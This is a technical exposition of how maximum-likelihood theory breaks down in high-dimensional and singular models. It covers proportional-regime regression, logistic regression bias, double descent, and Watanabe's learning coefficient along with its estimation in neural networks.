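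Averaging D²/2 instead removes the error. With s pairs, this estimator has variance 2σ⁴/s, which is the smallest of any unbiased estimator but still twice the Cramér–Rao bound of σ⁴/s. When n observations share a single unknown mean, the corresponding ratio is n/(n−1), which tends to 1 as n grows. Here each mean has only two observations, so the ratio stays at 2 however many pairs there are.

An MLE of a structural parameter can also converge to the truth and still be inefficient. Suppose several laboratories measure the same constant, each with its own unknown precision. The MLE a solves

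Σ wᵢ (x̄ᵢ − a)/vᵢ = 0,

where x̄ᵢ is the average of laboratory i, vᵢ is its mean squared deviation from a, and the weight wᵢ is its number of measurements nᵢ. By Neyman and Scott's variance formulas, the weights nᵢ − 2 give a smaller variance unless all laboratories make the same number of measurements. If half of them make three and half make ten, with equal precision, the variance of the MLE is 14% higher than with the better weights.

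One remedy is to condition on statistics that remove the incidental parameters from the likelihood. Given the average of a pair, the distribution of D does not depend on αᵢ, and maximum likelihood applied to the differences gives the corrected variance estimate. Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* recommends this approach for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose person i has baseline log-odds αᵢ of recovery, a treatment adds β, and we observe each person once with the treatment and once without. Among people who recover exactly once, the odds that they did so under treatment are e^β, whatever αᵢ is. The log of the ratio of the two counts therefore converges to β. For each of these people, ordinary maximum likelihood sets αᵢ to minus half its estimate of β, so the fitted log-odds of recovery under treatment are half that estimate. These log-odds must match the log of the ratio,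 so the estimate converges to 2β.

### Linear regression with many coefficients

Having many regression coefficients causes similar trouble, even though each one affects every observation. Let y = x·β + ε, where x contains p independent standard normal covariates and ε is normal noise with variance σ². The MLE of β is the least-squares estimate β̂. For a new x, the mean squared difference between the fitted and true values of x·β, called the excess risk, is the expected value of |β̂ − β|². If σ² is known, the excess log loss is the excess risk divided by 2σ², so the classical d/(2n), with d = p, corresponds to an excess risk of σ²p/n.

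The exact value is not hard to find. Let X be the n×p matrix of covariates. Given X, the covariance of β̂ is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of column j that lies outside the span of the other columns. Removing p − 1 directions from n leaves n − p + 1, so this squared length has a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of 1/χ² with k degrees of freedom is 1/(k−2). Adding up the p entries gives

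excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1).

With 1,000 examples, this is 25% above σ²p/n for 200 coefficients, twice as high for 500, and ten times as high for 900.

The Cramér–Rao bound still holds. Given X, the Fisher information in the sample is XᵀX/σ², and least squares attains the bound exactly whenever XᵀX is invertible. But replacing XᵀX with its mean, n times the identity, is no longer accurate. Each entry of XᵀX/n is close to its mean, but the p² small deviations together spread out the eigenvalues. When p/n = 0.5 and both are large, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n range from about 0.09 to 2.9 instead of lying near 1. The variance of least squares along each eigenvector is proportional to the inverse of its eigenvalue. These inverses average 2, so the average variance is twice what the approximation gives.

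The MLE of σ² is the average squared residual on the training data, and its mean is σ²(1 − p/n). When p/n = ½, this is half the true variance, as in the example of the pairs. So the training loss follows the classical formula, but the loss on new data is higher than that formula predicts.

Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, point out that when n and p grow in proportion, the error in each coefficient vanishes but the total error does not. With 500 coefficients and 1,000 examples, each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.045σ, but the 500 squared errors add up to σ².

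The limit with p/n fixed is called the proportional regime, and it is often more accurate than the fixed-p limit even for small data sets. Lei and colleagues simulated regressions with 50 observations and between 5 and 45 coefficients, using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. For normal and moderately heavy-tailed errors, the proportional approximation was closer to the simulated distribution at every value of p/n. For Cauchy errors, the fixed-p approximation was better when p/n was small.

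### Logistic regression

Least squares remains unbiased, but in logistic regression, where the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome are x·β, the MLE is biased. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent normal covariates, each with variance 1/4,000. They scaled the coefficients so that the true log-odds had variance 5, which puts 95% of the true probabilities between about 1% and 99%.

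They found three departures from the classical theory:

- The estimates scattered around a line with slope 1.499 instead of 1, so the MLE overstated effects by about 50%.
- For covariates with no effect, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75 over 10,000 simulated data sets. The inverse Fisher information predicts 2.66, so the variance was about 3.2 times too high.
- The usual likelihood-ratio test rejected a true null hypothesis 10.8% of the time at the 5% level, and 14 times too often at the 0.01% level.

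These errors make predictions overconfident. By their formulas, if someone's true log-odds are 2 (a probability of 88%), the fitted log-odds are centered on 3.0 (a probability of 95%), with a standard deviation of 2.1.

Sur and Candès also derive the correct limits. In the proportional regime, the distribution of the MLE depends on the coefficients only through γ², the variance of the true log-odds. Three equations in three unknowns determine the slope, the standard deviation and a factor for rescaling the likelihood-ratio statistic. In one example with ten observations per coefficient, the slope is 1.168 and the factor is 1.17. After rescaling, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 5.01% of the time at the 5% level. They estimate γ by discarding observations until the MLE stops existing, which happens at a point that depends on γ. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional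 Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) shows that the same slope applies to correlated normal covariates.

The MLE does not exist if some plane separates the training examples with outcome 1 from those with outcome 0. Scaling up the coefficients that define this plane then raises the likelihood without limit. With more coefficients, it is easier to find a direction that separates the two groups better than the true one does, which also explains why the estimates are too large well before the groups become fully separable. In the proportional regime, the MLE exists with probability tending to one if p/n is below

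min over t of E[max(Z − tV, 0)²],

and with probability tending to zero if p/n is above it. Here Z is standard normal, and V is independent of Z with density 2φ(v)/(1 + e^(−γv)), where φ is the standard normal density. Without any signal, this threshold is ½. With γ² = 5, it is about 0.33, so the MLE needs about three observations per coefficient to exist at all.

### Why the log-likelihood is no longer the best loss

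With a fixed number of parameters, no other loss has a smaller limiting variance than the log-likelihood. This fails when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample size, because errors in the other coefficients act as additional noise. When we estimate one coefficient of a linear regression, the part of yᵢ that the other coefficients leave unexplained is the error εᵢ plus the sum of x·(β − β̂) over those coefficients. With many coefficients, this sum is roughly normal, and its variance τ² is the excess risk. Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, proved this description correct for normal covariates and smooth, strongly convex losses.

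The extra noise lowers the Fisher information. If I is the information about the centre of the distribution of ε, the information after adding normal noise of variance τ² is at most I/(1 + τ²I). The variance of each coefficient, multiplied by n, is τ²n/p, because τ² is the sum of p such variances. It is at least the inverse of the reduced information, so

τ²n/p ≥ 1/I + τ².

Solving for τ² gives τ² ≥ p/((n−p)I). Each coefficient's variance is therefore at least n/(n−p) times the classical bound of 1/(nI). Least squares attains the larger bound when the errors are normal.

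The best loss is suited to the blurred errors, not to ε alone. *High-dimensional regression* (Bean, 2013) gives a formula for it when the error density is log-concave, from joint work with El Karoui, Bickel, Lim and Yu. The best loss changes with p/n, even for a fixed error distribution. For Laplace errors, the MLE minimises the sum of absolute residuals and has half the variance of least squares when p/n is close to zero. In their simulations, least squares does better when p/n is above about 0.3. Adding normal noise to a Laplace error brings its distribution closer to normal, which favours the squared loss.

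At p/n = 0.5, with Laplace errors of scale 1, the classical excess risk is 0.5 and Donoho and Montanari's lower bound is 1. Least squares has an excess risk of 2 and the best convex loss has 1.82, so the benefit of knowing the error distribution has nearly disappeared.

Outliers also do more damage. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, let an adversary replace a fraction of normal errors with arbitrary ones. Let I now be the smallest Fisher information per observation that the adversary can achieve. The worst-case variance of the best-tuned Huber estimator is 1/(I − p/n), on a scale where the classical value is 1/I. It is infinite if I ≤ p/n, that is, if the data carry at most one unit of information per parameter. With two observations per parameter, this happens once the adversary replaces 19% of the errors.

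Another simulation used 500 observations and 250 parameters. When 5% of the errors were bad, the standard error was about 1.85 whether the bad errors had size 5 or size 100. When 18.75% were bad, the standard error rose from 3.5 at size 5 to 38 at size 100.

### More parameters than examples

When the number of parameters p exceeds the number of observations n, a linear regression can fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways. All of these solutions have the same likelihood, so maximizing the likelihood does not single out one of them. Lei and colleagues note that no inference about the coefficients β is possible without further assumptions. Predictions can still be good, but their quality depends on which solution the algorithm finds.

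Gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest length |β̂|. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the estimate never leaves their span, and this span contains only one exact fit. With independent standard normal covariates, the span of n inputs captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of β and misses the rest. The noise contributes a second term, which follows from the earlier chi-squared argument with rows and columns exchanged:

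excess risk = |β|²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

In the table, p = 1,000, σ² = 1 and |β|² = 4. A rule that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 4. The last column shows ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ|β|², with λ set to its best value, pσ²/|β|² = 250.

| Examples n | Classical σ²p/n | Least squares, or shortest exact fit | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
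| 500 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 9.49 | 1.72 |
| 1,100 | 0.91 | 10.1 | 1.42 |
| 1,500 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Without a penalty, the error falls as n grows, rises to a peak near n = p, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also appears when the data are fixed and the model grows. Near n = p, the model has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly, and XᵀX has some eigenvalues close to zero, so matching the noise requires very large coefficients. With far more parameters than examples, the exact fit with the smallest norm spreads the noise thinly over many coefficients.

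The error triples as the sample grows from 500 to 900 examples, even though the model is correct. The theorems on monotone learning curves do not cover this case, because the MLE is not unique in this range. Ridge regression removes the peak, and its error falls at every step. Like the James–Stein estimator, it accepts some bias to reduce variance.

### When a constraint misleads maximum likelihood

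Ridge regression is equivalent to maximising the likelihood under a limit on |β|. Whether a correct limit on the size of the parameters repairs maximum likelihood in this way depends on how one measures size, as *Revisiting mean estimation over ℓp balls* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) shows.

They study how to estimate d means θ from a vector Y of normal measurements with standard deviation σ, given that Σ|θⱼ|^q ≤ 1 (their paper calls the exponent p). The MLE is the point closest to Y that satisfies this constraint. They compare its worst-case squared error with the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can have. For q ≥ 2, and for q up to 1 + 1/(1 + log d), the MLE is within a constant factor of the minimax error at every noise level. For q between these two ranges, its worst-case error exceeds the minimax error by a factor that grows without limit with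 d, for essentially every noise level at which the constraint helps.

Consider q = 1.5, a million means, and σ = 0.1, which corresponds to averaging 100 observations with variance 1. Let one mean be 1 and the others zero. The noise puts Y far outside the allowed set, so the MLE has to shrink it. Each coordinate of the MLE is the solution ψ of

ψ + λψ^(q−1) = |Yⱼ|,

with the sign of Yⱼ and a common λ that brings the total within the limit. For q between 1 and 2, this never sets a small coordinate to zero. The million small leftovers use up nearly the whole allowance, which requires a λ of about 11.7, and the coordinate whose true value is 1 shrinks to 0.007. The total squared error is about 1.0, no better than always answering zero.

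Soft thresholding moves every coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that would cross it. With the threshold that Aolaritei and colleagues quote, which is 0.46 here, its error is about 0.22. The MLE becomes rate-optimal again only when n reaches the order of d^(2/q), which is 100 million observations in this example. If d grows as fast as e^(√n), the error of the MLE does not shrink, while the minimax error falls like n^(−(2−q)/4).

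### The Bayes-optimal error

In the proportional regime, where p is comparable to n, no estimator can attain the inverse Fisher information, so the usual benchmark is the Bayes-optimal error. This is the smallest average error that any method can achieve when the parameters are drawn from an assumed distribution. For squared error, the posterior mean achieves it.

The idea of extra noise also gives its value. Suppose the p coefficients are independent and normal with variance b, and let E be the Bayes-optimal excess risk. Each coefficient is estimated from n observations with noise variance σ² + E, because the errors in the other coefficients add E. Its posterior variance is then 1/(1/b + n/(σ² + E)), and the p posterior variances add up to E:

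E = p/(1/b + n/(σ² + E)).

This equation becomes exact in the proportional regime. With a normal prior, the posterior mean is ridge regression with λ = σ²/b, so the ridge column in the table is the Bayes-optimal error for b = 4/1,000. As the prior widens, the equation's value approaches σ²p/(n−p), the error of least squares.

For the same prior and 500 examples, the van Trees inequality gives a lower bound of 1.33, but the Bayes-optimal error is 2.56. The bound is valid but loose because, like the classical formula, it uses the average information and so leaves out the extra error caused by an uneven XᵀX.

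The Bayes-optimal error depends on the assumed distribution of the parameters, whereas the Cramér–Rao bound does not. This dependence matters little in the example, because the covariates have no preferred direction and ridge regression has the same error for every β of a given length. If most coefficients are exactly zero, methods that exploit this can do much better than ridge regression, and the Bayes-optimal error is lower.

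Computing a posterior mean over thousands of parameters is usually hard. Advani and Ganguli's *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation* shows that minimising a modified convex loss and penalty can give the same answer when the densities of the parameters and the noise are both log-concave. Otherwise, such methods may not reach the optimum. Celentano and Montanari's *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties* (2019) finds that convex penalties come close to it in some settings but not in general.

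### Enough data, but no fast way to use it

A nonlinear model can have a much larger gap between the number of examples needed in principle and the number that known fast algorithms need. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies single-index models, in which the output depends on d normal inputs only through their projection z onto one unknown direction. About d examples contain enough information to find that direction. A statistical-query algorithm, which uses the data only through noisy averages, needs at least on the order of d^(s/2) examples when s ≥ 2. The value of s depends on how the output varies with z. It is at most 2 if the output is a polynomial in z, and 4 if the output is z²exp(−z²).

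For s = 4 and d = 1,000, that means roughly a million examples instead of a thousand. So many are needed because a random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the true one, or 0.03 here, and the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the overlap raised to the power s − 1, which is about 0.00003. The likelihood may well peak in the right place, but near the starting point its gradient has only a tiny component toward that peak.

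Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs even more examples, about d^(s−1), which is a billion in this case. Chen and colleagues modify the gradient training of a two-layer network, partly by perturbing its weights, and prove that the modified method needs only about d^(s/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with s = 4, the number of examples needed grew roughly as d². The lower limit does not apply to fast algorithms that use individual examples in other ways, so it does not prove that the gap is unavoidable.

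## Models with a degenerate Fisher information matrix

Classical theory fails in the proportional regime because there are too many parameters, but it can also fail with only one or two if the Fisher information matrix has no inverse at the true parameter. The Cramér–Rao bound is then infinite in some direction, and the normal limit for the MLE no longer applies. This happens in mixtures, factor models and neural networks. Murfet, Wei and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs by zero, the matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Some of this degeneracy is harmless.

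### Redundant parameters and singular points

A single ReLU unit computes a·max(bx, 0). If b is positive, doubling b and halving a leaves the output unchanged, so the two weights matter only through their product c = ab. When a and b are both positive, we can replace them with the coordinates c and log b. The data determine c as in any regular one-parameter model, and log b has no effect on predictions. The excess log loss is therefore 1/(2n), instead of the 2/(2n) of a regular two-parameter model.

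In a larger network, this redundancy reduces the effective number of parameters by one per hidden unit. A network with ten inputs, one output and 50 hidden ReLU units has 601 weights and biases, but 551 effective parameters if the true function needs all 50 units.

For a unit that computes a·tanh(bx), the set of equivalent parameters depends on the true function. If the true function is 2·tanh(3x), only (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) produce it, and the model is regular around each of these points. If the true function is zero, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 produces it. These points form two lines that cross at the origin, and no smooth change of coordinates turns the crossing into a single line.

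Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* that if all equivalent parameters are merged into one point, the neighbourhood of a singular point generally becomes infinite-dimensional. In the example, every value of b gives a different direction, tanh(bx), in which the model can move away from the zero function, and no finite set of directions generates them all.

### A mixture with zero information at the truth

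The simplest example has one parameter. Half of the observations come from N(θ, 1) and half from N(−θ, 1), and in truth θ = 0, so there is only one cluster. With φ as the standard normal density, the model's density is

f(x; θ) = φ(x) exp(−θ²/2) cosh(θx),

and its score is x·tanh(θx) − θ. At θ = 0 the score is zero for every x, so the Fisher information is zero. Moving the clusters apart symmetrically leaves the mean of the data unchanged and raises their variance to 1 + θ², so the data inform us about θ² rather than θ. For small θ,

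log f(x; θ) − log f(x; 0) ≈ ½ θ²(x² − 1).

With η = θ² as the parameter, the score at zero is ½(x² − 1) and the information is ½. The natural estimate of η is the average of x², minus 1, which has standard deviation √(2/n). If this estimate is zero or negative, as it is in about half of all samples, the MLE of θ is exactly 0. Otherwise θ̂ is roughly the square root of the estimate.

With 10,000 observations, the standard deviation of the estimate of θ² is 0.014, so a typical nonzero θ̂ is about 0.1. A regular model with Fisher information 1 per observation would give an error of about 0.01. The error in θ² shrinks like n^(−1/2), but the error in θ shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving the error in θ takes 16 times as much data.

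Wu and Zhou (2019), in *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality*, prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. For clusters in d dimensions, the rate is (d/n)^(1/4). If the true θ has length s, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order s or √(d/n)/s, whichever is smaller. The second expression is smaller once s exceeds (d/n)^(1/4), and it scales like the Cramér–Rao bound because the information is about 2θ² for small θ.

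The slow rate depends on the symmetry. In *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018) fitted the same model with known but unequal weights to data from one normal distribution. With weights 0.3 and 0.7, the error fell like n^(−0.48), close to the usual n^(−1/2). Unequal weights make the mixture's mean proportional to θ, so the Fisher information at θ = 0 is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16.

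Estimating the common variance as well makes θ even harder to estimate. A smaller fitted variance can offset the θ² that the clusters add to the variance of the data, so the clusters first show up in the fourth moment. *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models* (2019) finds that the error in θ shrinks like n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

A flat likelihood also slows the computation. Statisticians usually fit mixtures with expectation-maximization (EM), which here replaces θ by the average of x·tanh(θx) at each step. With unlimited data and θ = 0, one step maps θ to about θ − θ³, so the estimate is about 1/√(2t) after t steps. The estimate takes about 50 steps to reach 0.1 and 5,000 to reach 0.01. In a regular model, EM typically reduces the error by a constant factor at each step.

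### Weak signals

Many models resemble the mixture in that each observation depends on something nobody records, such as the cluster it came from or, in cryo-electron microscopy, the direction from which the microscope sees a molecule. Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*, ask how many observations such models need when the signal is weak. They multiply the signal by a small number κ and expand the likelihood ratio against pure noise in powers of κ:

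f(x; θ, κ)/f(x; 0) = 1 + κφ₁(x; θ) + κ²φ₂(x; θ) + …

If the densities at two values of θ first differ in the order-r term of their expansion in κ, they differ by about κ^r. The KL divergence between them is then of order κ^(2r), so telling them apart takes on the order of κ^(−2r) observations. For the symmetric mixture with clusters at ±κ, r = 2. Distinguishing clusters at ±0.1 from a single normal distribution therefore takes on the order of 10,000 observations, and clusters at ±0.05 take on the order of 160,000.

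Fisher information can miss part of this cost. To estimate θ to within ε, the required number of observations is of order

max{κ^(−2r_glob), κ^(−2r_loc)/ε²}.

Here r_loc is the order at which the expansion separates nearby parameter values, and r_glob, which can be larger, is the order at which it separates all of them. The second term agrees with the Cramér–Rao bound, because the information in the hardest direction is of order κ^(2r_loc). The first term comes from the observations needed to find the right neighbourhood, and it can't be found by a calculation at the true parameter. If κ = 0.1, r_glob = 3 and r_loc = 2, any accuracy coarser than 0.1 takes about a million observations, and an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 100 million.

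Balanov and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood achieves the required order κ^(−2r_glob) for a fixed accuracy, under regularity conditions and provided that terms of different orders do not nearly cancel. If near-cancellation is allowed, no estimator achieves this order. These results hold up to constant factors, so they do not show that any method is efficient in the Cramér–Rao sense.

### Counting parameters by volume

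Although θ is hard to estimate in the mixture, errors in θ barely affect predictions. The KL divergence K(θ) from the truth to the model is about θ⁴/4, so an error of 0.1 in θ raises the expected log loss by only about 0.000025. Sumio Watanabe built a general theory of singular models on this divergence.

The theory starts from the set where K is zero, which contains all true parameters, and measures how much room there is around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(θ) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks,

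V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for a constant C, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m. Watanabe's theory calls λ the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. In a regular model K is quadratic, so the region is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, and λ = d/2.

A Bayesian who predicts each example from the previous ones assigns to the whole data set a probability equal to its average likelihood under the prior. Relative to the true distribution, this average is roughly ∫ exp(−nK(θ)) q(θ) dθ, where q is the prior density. The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the total excess log loss over n examples:

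λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The expected excess log loss on the next example is therefore about λ/n, which sums to about λ log n over n examples, just as d/(2n) sums to about (d/2) log n in a regular model. Randomness in the data adds a term that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe proves this for well-specified models that are analytic in their parameters, with some extensions to misspecified models. If the prior is positive at the true parameters, λ is at most d/2.

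Now take K = a²b², which is what the tanh unit gives near the origin, up to a constant, when the true function is zero. In the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the condition a²b² ≤ ε holds on a fraction

√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

of the area, so λ = ½ and m = 2. With ε = 0.0001, this fraction is 5.6%. For the regular K = a² + b², which has λ = 1, it is 0.008%. The Bayesian excess loss for the tanh unit is therefore about ½/n instead of 1/n. It is somewhat lower still at moderate n, because the log log n term subtracts 1/(n log n).

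More complicated divergences need a change of variables that turns K into a product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that one always exists for analytic functions. If the new form is u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … and the change of variables multiplies volumes by |u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · …|, then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a small neural network with

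K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Substituting c = ab(bu − 1) gives K = a²b⁴(u² + 1), with a volume factor of |ab²|. The ratio is (1+1)/2 = 1 for a and (2+1)/4 = ¾ for b. The other substitutions needed to cover the whole space give no smaller ratio, so λ = ¾, half the regular value of 3/2.

### Maximum likelihood compared with averaging

In regular models, maximum likelihood and Bayesian prediction have the same excess loss in large samples. In singular models they generally do not, because the MLE can lie in whichever of many directions away from the truth best fits the noise.

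Suppose we look for a bump of unknown height a and unknown position in a noisy signal that has room for ten non-overlapping bumps. The signal actually contains no bump, so the model is correct at any position when a = 0. At any given position, the fitted height reflects only noise and adds Z²/(2n) to the loss, where Z is standard normal. The MLE picks the position with the largest Z². The largest of ten independent squares averages 3.8, so the expected excess loss is at least 1.9/n. With room for 1,000 bumps, it is at least about 6/n.

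K depends only on a² here, so λ = ½, and the Bayesian excess loss tends to 0.5/n however many positions there are. Averaging over positions reduces the effect of the noisiest one. Murfet and colleagues explain that, in general, the excess loss of the MLE is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a random process over the set of equivalent parameters and usually exceeds λ. In the bump example, C also exceeds d/2 = 1.

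Averaging over only the last layers of a network takes less computation. In an experiment with small ReLU networks, researchers trained each network, froze its early layers, and sampled the 18 weights of the last two layers from their posterior. Averaging over these samples gave better predictions than the single trained network. Approximating the posterior by a normal distribution, which is justified only in regular models, made the loss at least ten times higher than with the other methods.

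Bayesian prediction does not always have a lower loss than the MLE. In the symmetric mixture, the excess loss of the MLE averages 1/(4n), because θ̂ is zero in half of the samples. Since K is proportional to θ⁴, λ is ¼ and the Bayesian loss is also 1/(4n) if the prior is positive and smooth in θ. A prior proportional to √I(θ), which Harold Jeffreys proposed as a neutral choice, vanishes at θ = 0 and raises λ to ½. The Bayesian loss is then 1/(2n), twice that of the MLE. Watanabe shows that λ is at least d/2 under this prior in any singular model, so the singularity does not reduce the Bayesian loss below the d/(2n) of a regular model.

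Akaike's d/n, the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss, also needs a replacement. For Bayesian prediction the gap is 2ν/n, where the singular fluctuation ν equals d/2 in regular well-specified models. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2018) proves that in regression one can estimate this gap from the training data, without knowing λ or the true function, by measuring how much the fitted values vary across the posterior.

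### Exact values of λ

Each new model needs its own calculation, and in most networks the algebra is out of reach. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, solved one important case. Factor analysis explains the correlations among p measured variables by k hidden factors. If the data really have r ≤ k factors, then for almost all true covariance matrices

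λ = (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4, with m = 1.

With ten variables and two factors, the model has 30 parameters. Rotating the factors doesn't change the distribution, which leaves 29 effective parameters, so λ is 14.5 when there are two true factors. It falls to 12.25 with one true factor and 10 with none. The rotation is a harmless redundancy, but these further drops come from genuine singularities. Drton and colleagues show for k = 1 that λ is even lower at some covariance matrices.

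*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) finds λ for a matrix written as a product of two thinner ones, a factorization commonly used to fill in missing entries. For a 100×100 matrix of true rank 2, fitted with an inner dimension of 10, the formula gives λ = 582.

| Model and truth | Parameters d | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric mixture, one true cluster | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
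| tanh unit, true function zero | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Watanabe's small network | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Two factors, ten variables, no true factor | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 100×100 product, inner dimension 10, true rank 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 582 |

Wang and Yang also prove a bound for finite samples, which Watanabe's asymptotic formulas do not provide. It limits the average excess loss of parameters drawn from a Gibbs posterior, a distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−ωn · training loss). With probability at least 1 − δ, this average is at most

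(2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn)) · [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + constant],

where L depends on the noise and on the range of the predictions. For ReLU networks they use an earlier result that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function. If a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output suffices, λ is at most 30.5 however large the trained network is.

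The bound depends on λ in the right way but is far from tight. For squared loss with noise variance 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, the best ω makes the first term 144·λ·log n/n, or about 2,000·λ/n with a million examples. The constant can also be larger than λ log n. For the 100×100 matrix, it is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, where H is the inner dimension and d₁ and d₂ are the matrix's side lengths. This is about 270,000, while λ log n is about 8,000 with a million examples.

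Two other papers extend the list of cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ at a point for any polynomial in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the parameters to a smaller region where the algebra is manageable. A smaller region has less volume, so the λ found there is an upper bound on the true value.

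### Estimating λ in trained networks

For a deep network one can estimate λ by sampling. The quantity of interest is the local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume near the parameters θ* that training found. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, test a method that works as follows:

1. Draw parameters from a distribution proportional to exp(−βnL_n(θ) − γ|θ − θ*|²), where L_n is the training loss, β = 1/log n, and γ keeps the samples near θ*.
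2. Average the training loss of the samples and subtract the loss at θ*.
3. Multiply the difference by nβ.

In a regular model, each direction adds 1/(2β) to the average of nL_n, so d directions add d/(2β), and multiplying by β gives d/2. In a singular model, the directions add λ/β in total, so multiplying by β gives λ. (Furman and Lau print this factor as 1/β, but Watanabe's theorem requires β.) With a million examples and β = 1/log n, if the samples' average loss is 0.01 above the loss at θ*, the estimate of λ is about 720.

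Furman and Lau draw the samples using stochastic gradient descent with added normal noise. This sampler agreed almost exactly with a slower, more reliable one in ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. They then tested linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived λ exactly, and the estimates matched the theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The comparison is slightly loose, because the formula gives the smallest λ over all true parameters and the method estimates λ at one of them.

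Other tests show moderate errors. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted 100×100 matrices of rank r, for which λ should be 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed 87.3r − 0.429r², which is 12% too low at r = 50. They were also too low for polynomials of degree up to 1,000, where λ should be half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada attributes this to the limited input range, on which different coefficients might give the same function, but polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. A likelier reason is that 500 examples cannot determine 1,000 coefficients, so the loss is flat in many directions at the scale of the sampling.

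The estimate also depends on the choice of nβ. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the bias shrinks only as 1/log(nβ). A larger nβ makes the samples move less and the estimate noisier, but if nβ is too small, the samples can move into a different valley of the loss.

No exact values of λ are available for large language models, so researchers check the estimates indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use the link between volume and description length. If a wide region of parameters gives nearly the same loss, the weights can be stored with less precision, and they prove that the model's description length grows like λ log n. In the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, weights were harder to compress when estimates of λ were higher. When the weights were compressed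 by reducing their precision, the relation was linear over much of training. This supports ranking models by their estimates, but it does not show that the estimates have the right size.

### Do gradient methods behave like a posterior?

The λ/n law describes a learner that averages its predictions over a posterior. Gradient descent instead gives a deep network a single parameter vector, which *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges need not be among the most probable under the posterior. Another objection to applying the law is that real data sets are finite and the true function rarely matches a smaller network, so the truth may not lie exactly on a singularity.

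Watanabe's theory has an answer to the second objection. Divide the parameter space into regions, and let L_k be the lowest expected loss in region k and λ_k its learning coefficient. The posterior favours the region with the smallest value of

nL_k + λ_k log n.

Suppose one region has λ = 100 and a loss 0.001 higher than another region with λ = 150. The posterior concentrates on the simpler region until n is about 670,000, then jumps to the more accurate one. A singularity can therefore govern learning up to large sample sizes even if the true distribution is only near it. However, the formula leaves out bounded terms, and nobody knows how large n must be before those terms are negligible for a network with billions of parameters.

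On the first objection, some researchers argue that stochastic gradient descent resembles posterior sampling. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous medium. It concludes that, for reasonable settings, the parameters settle locally into a version of the posterior at a different temperature, restricted to places the algorithm can reach. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites Khan and Rue's derivation of gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian update.

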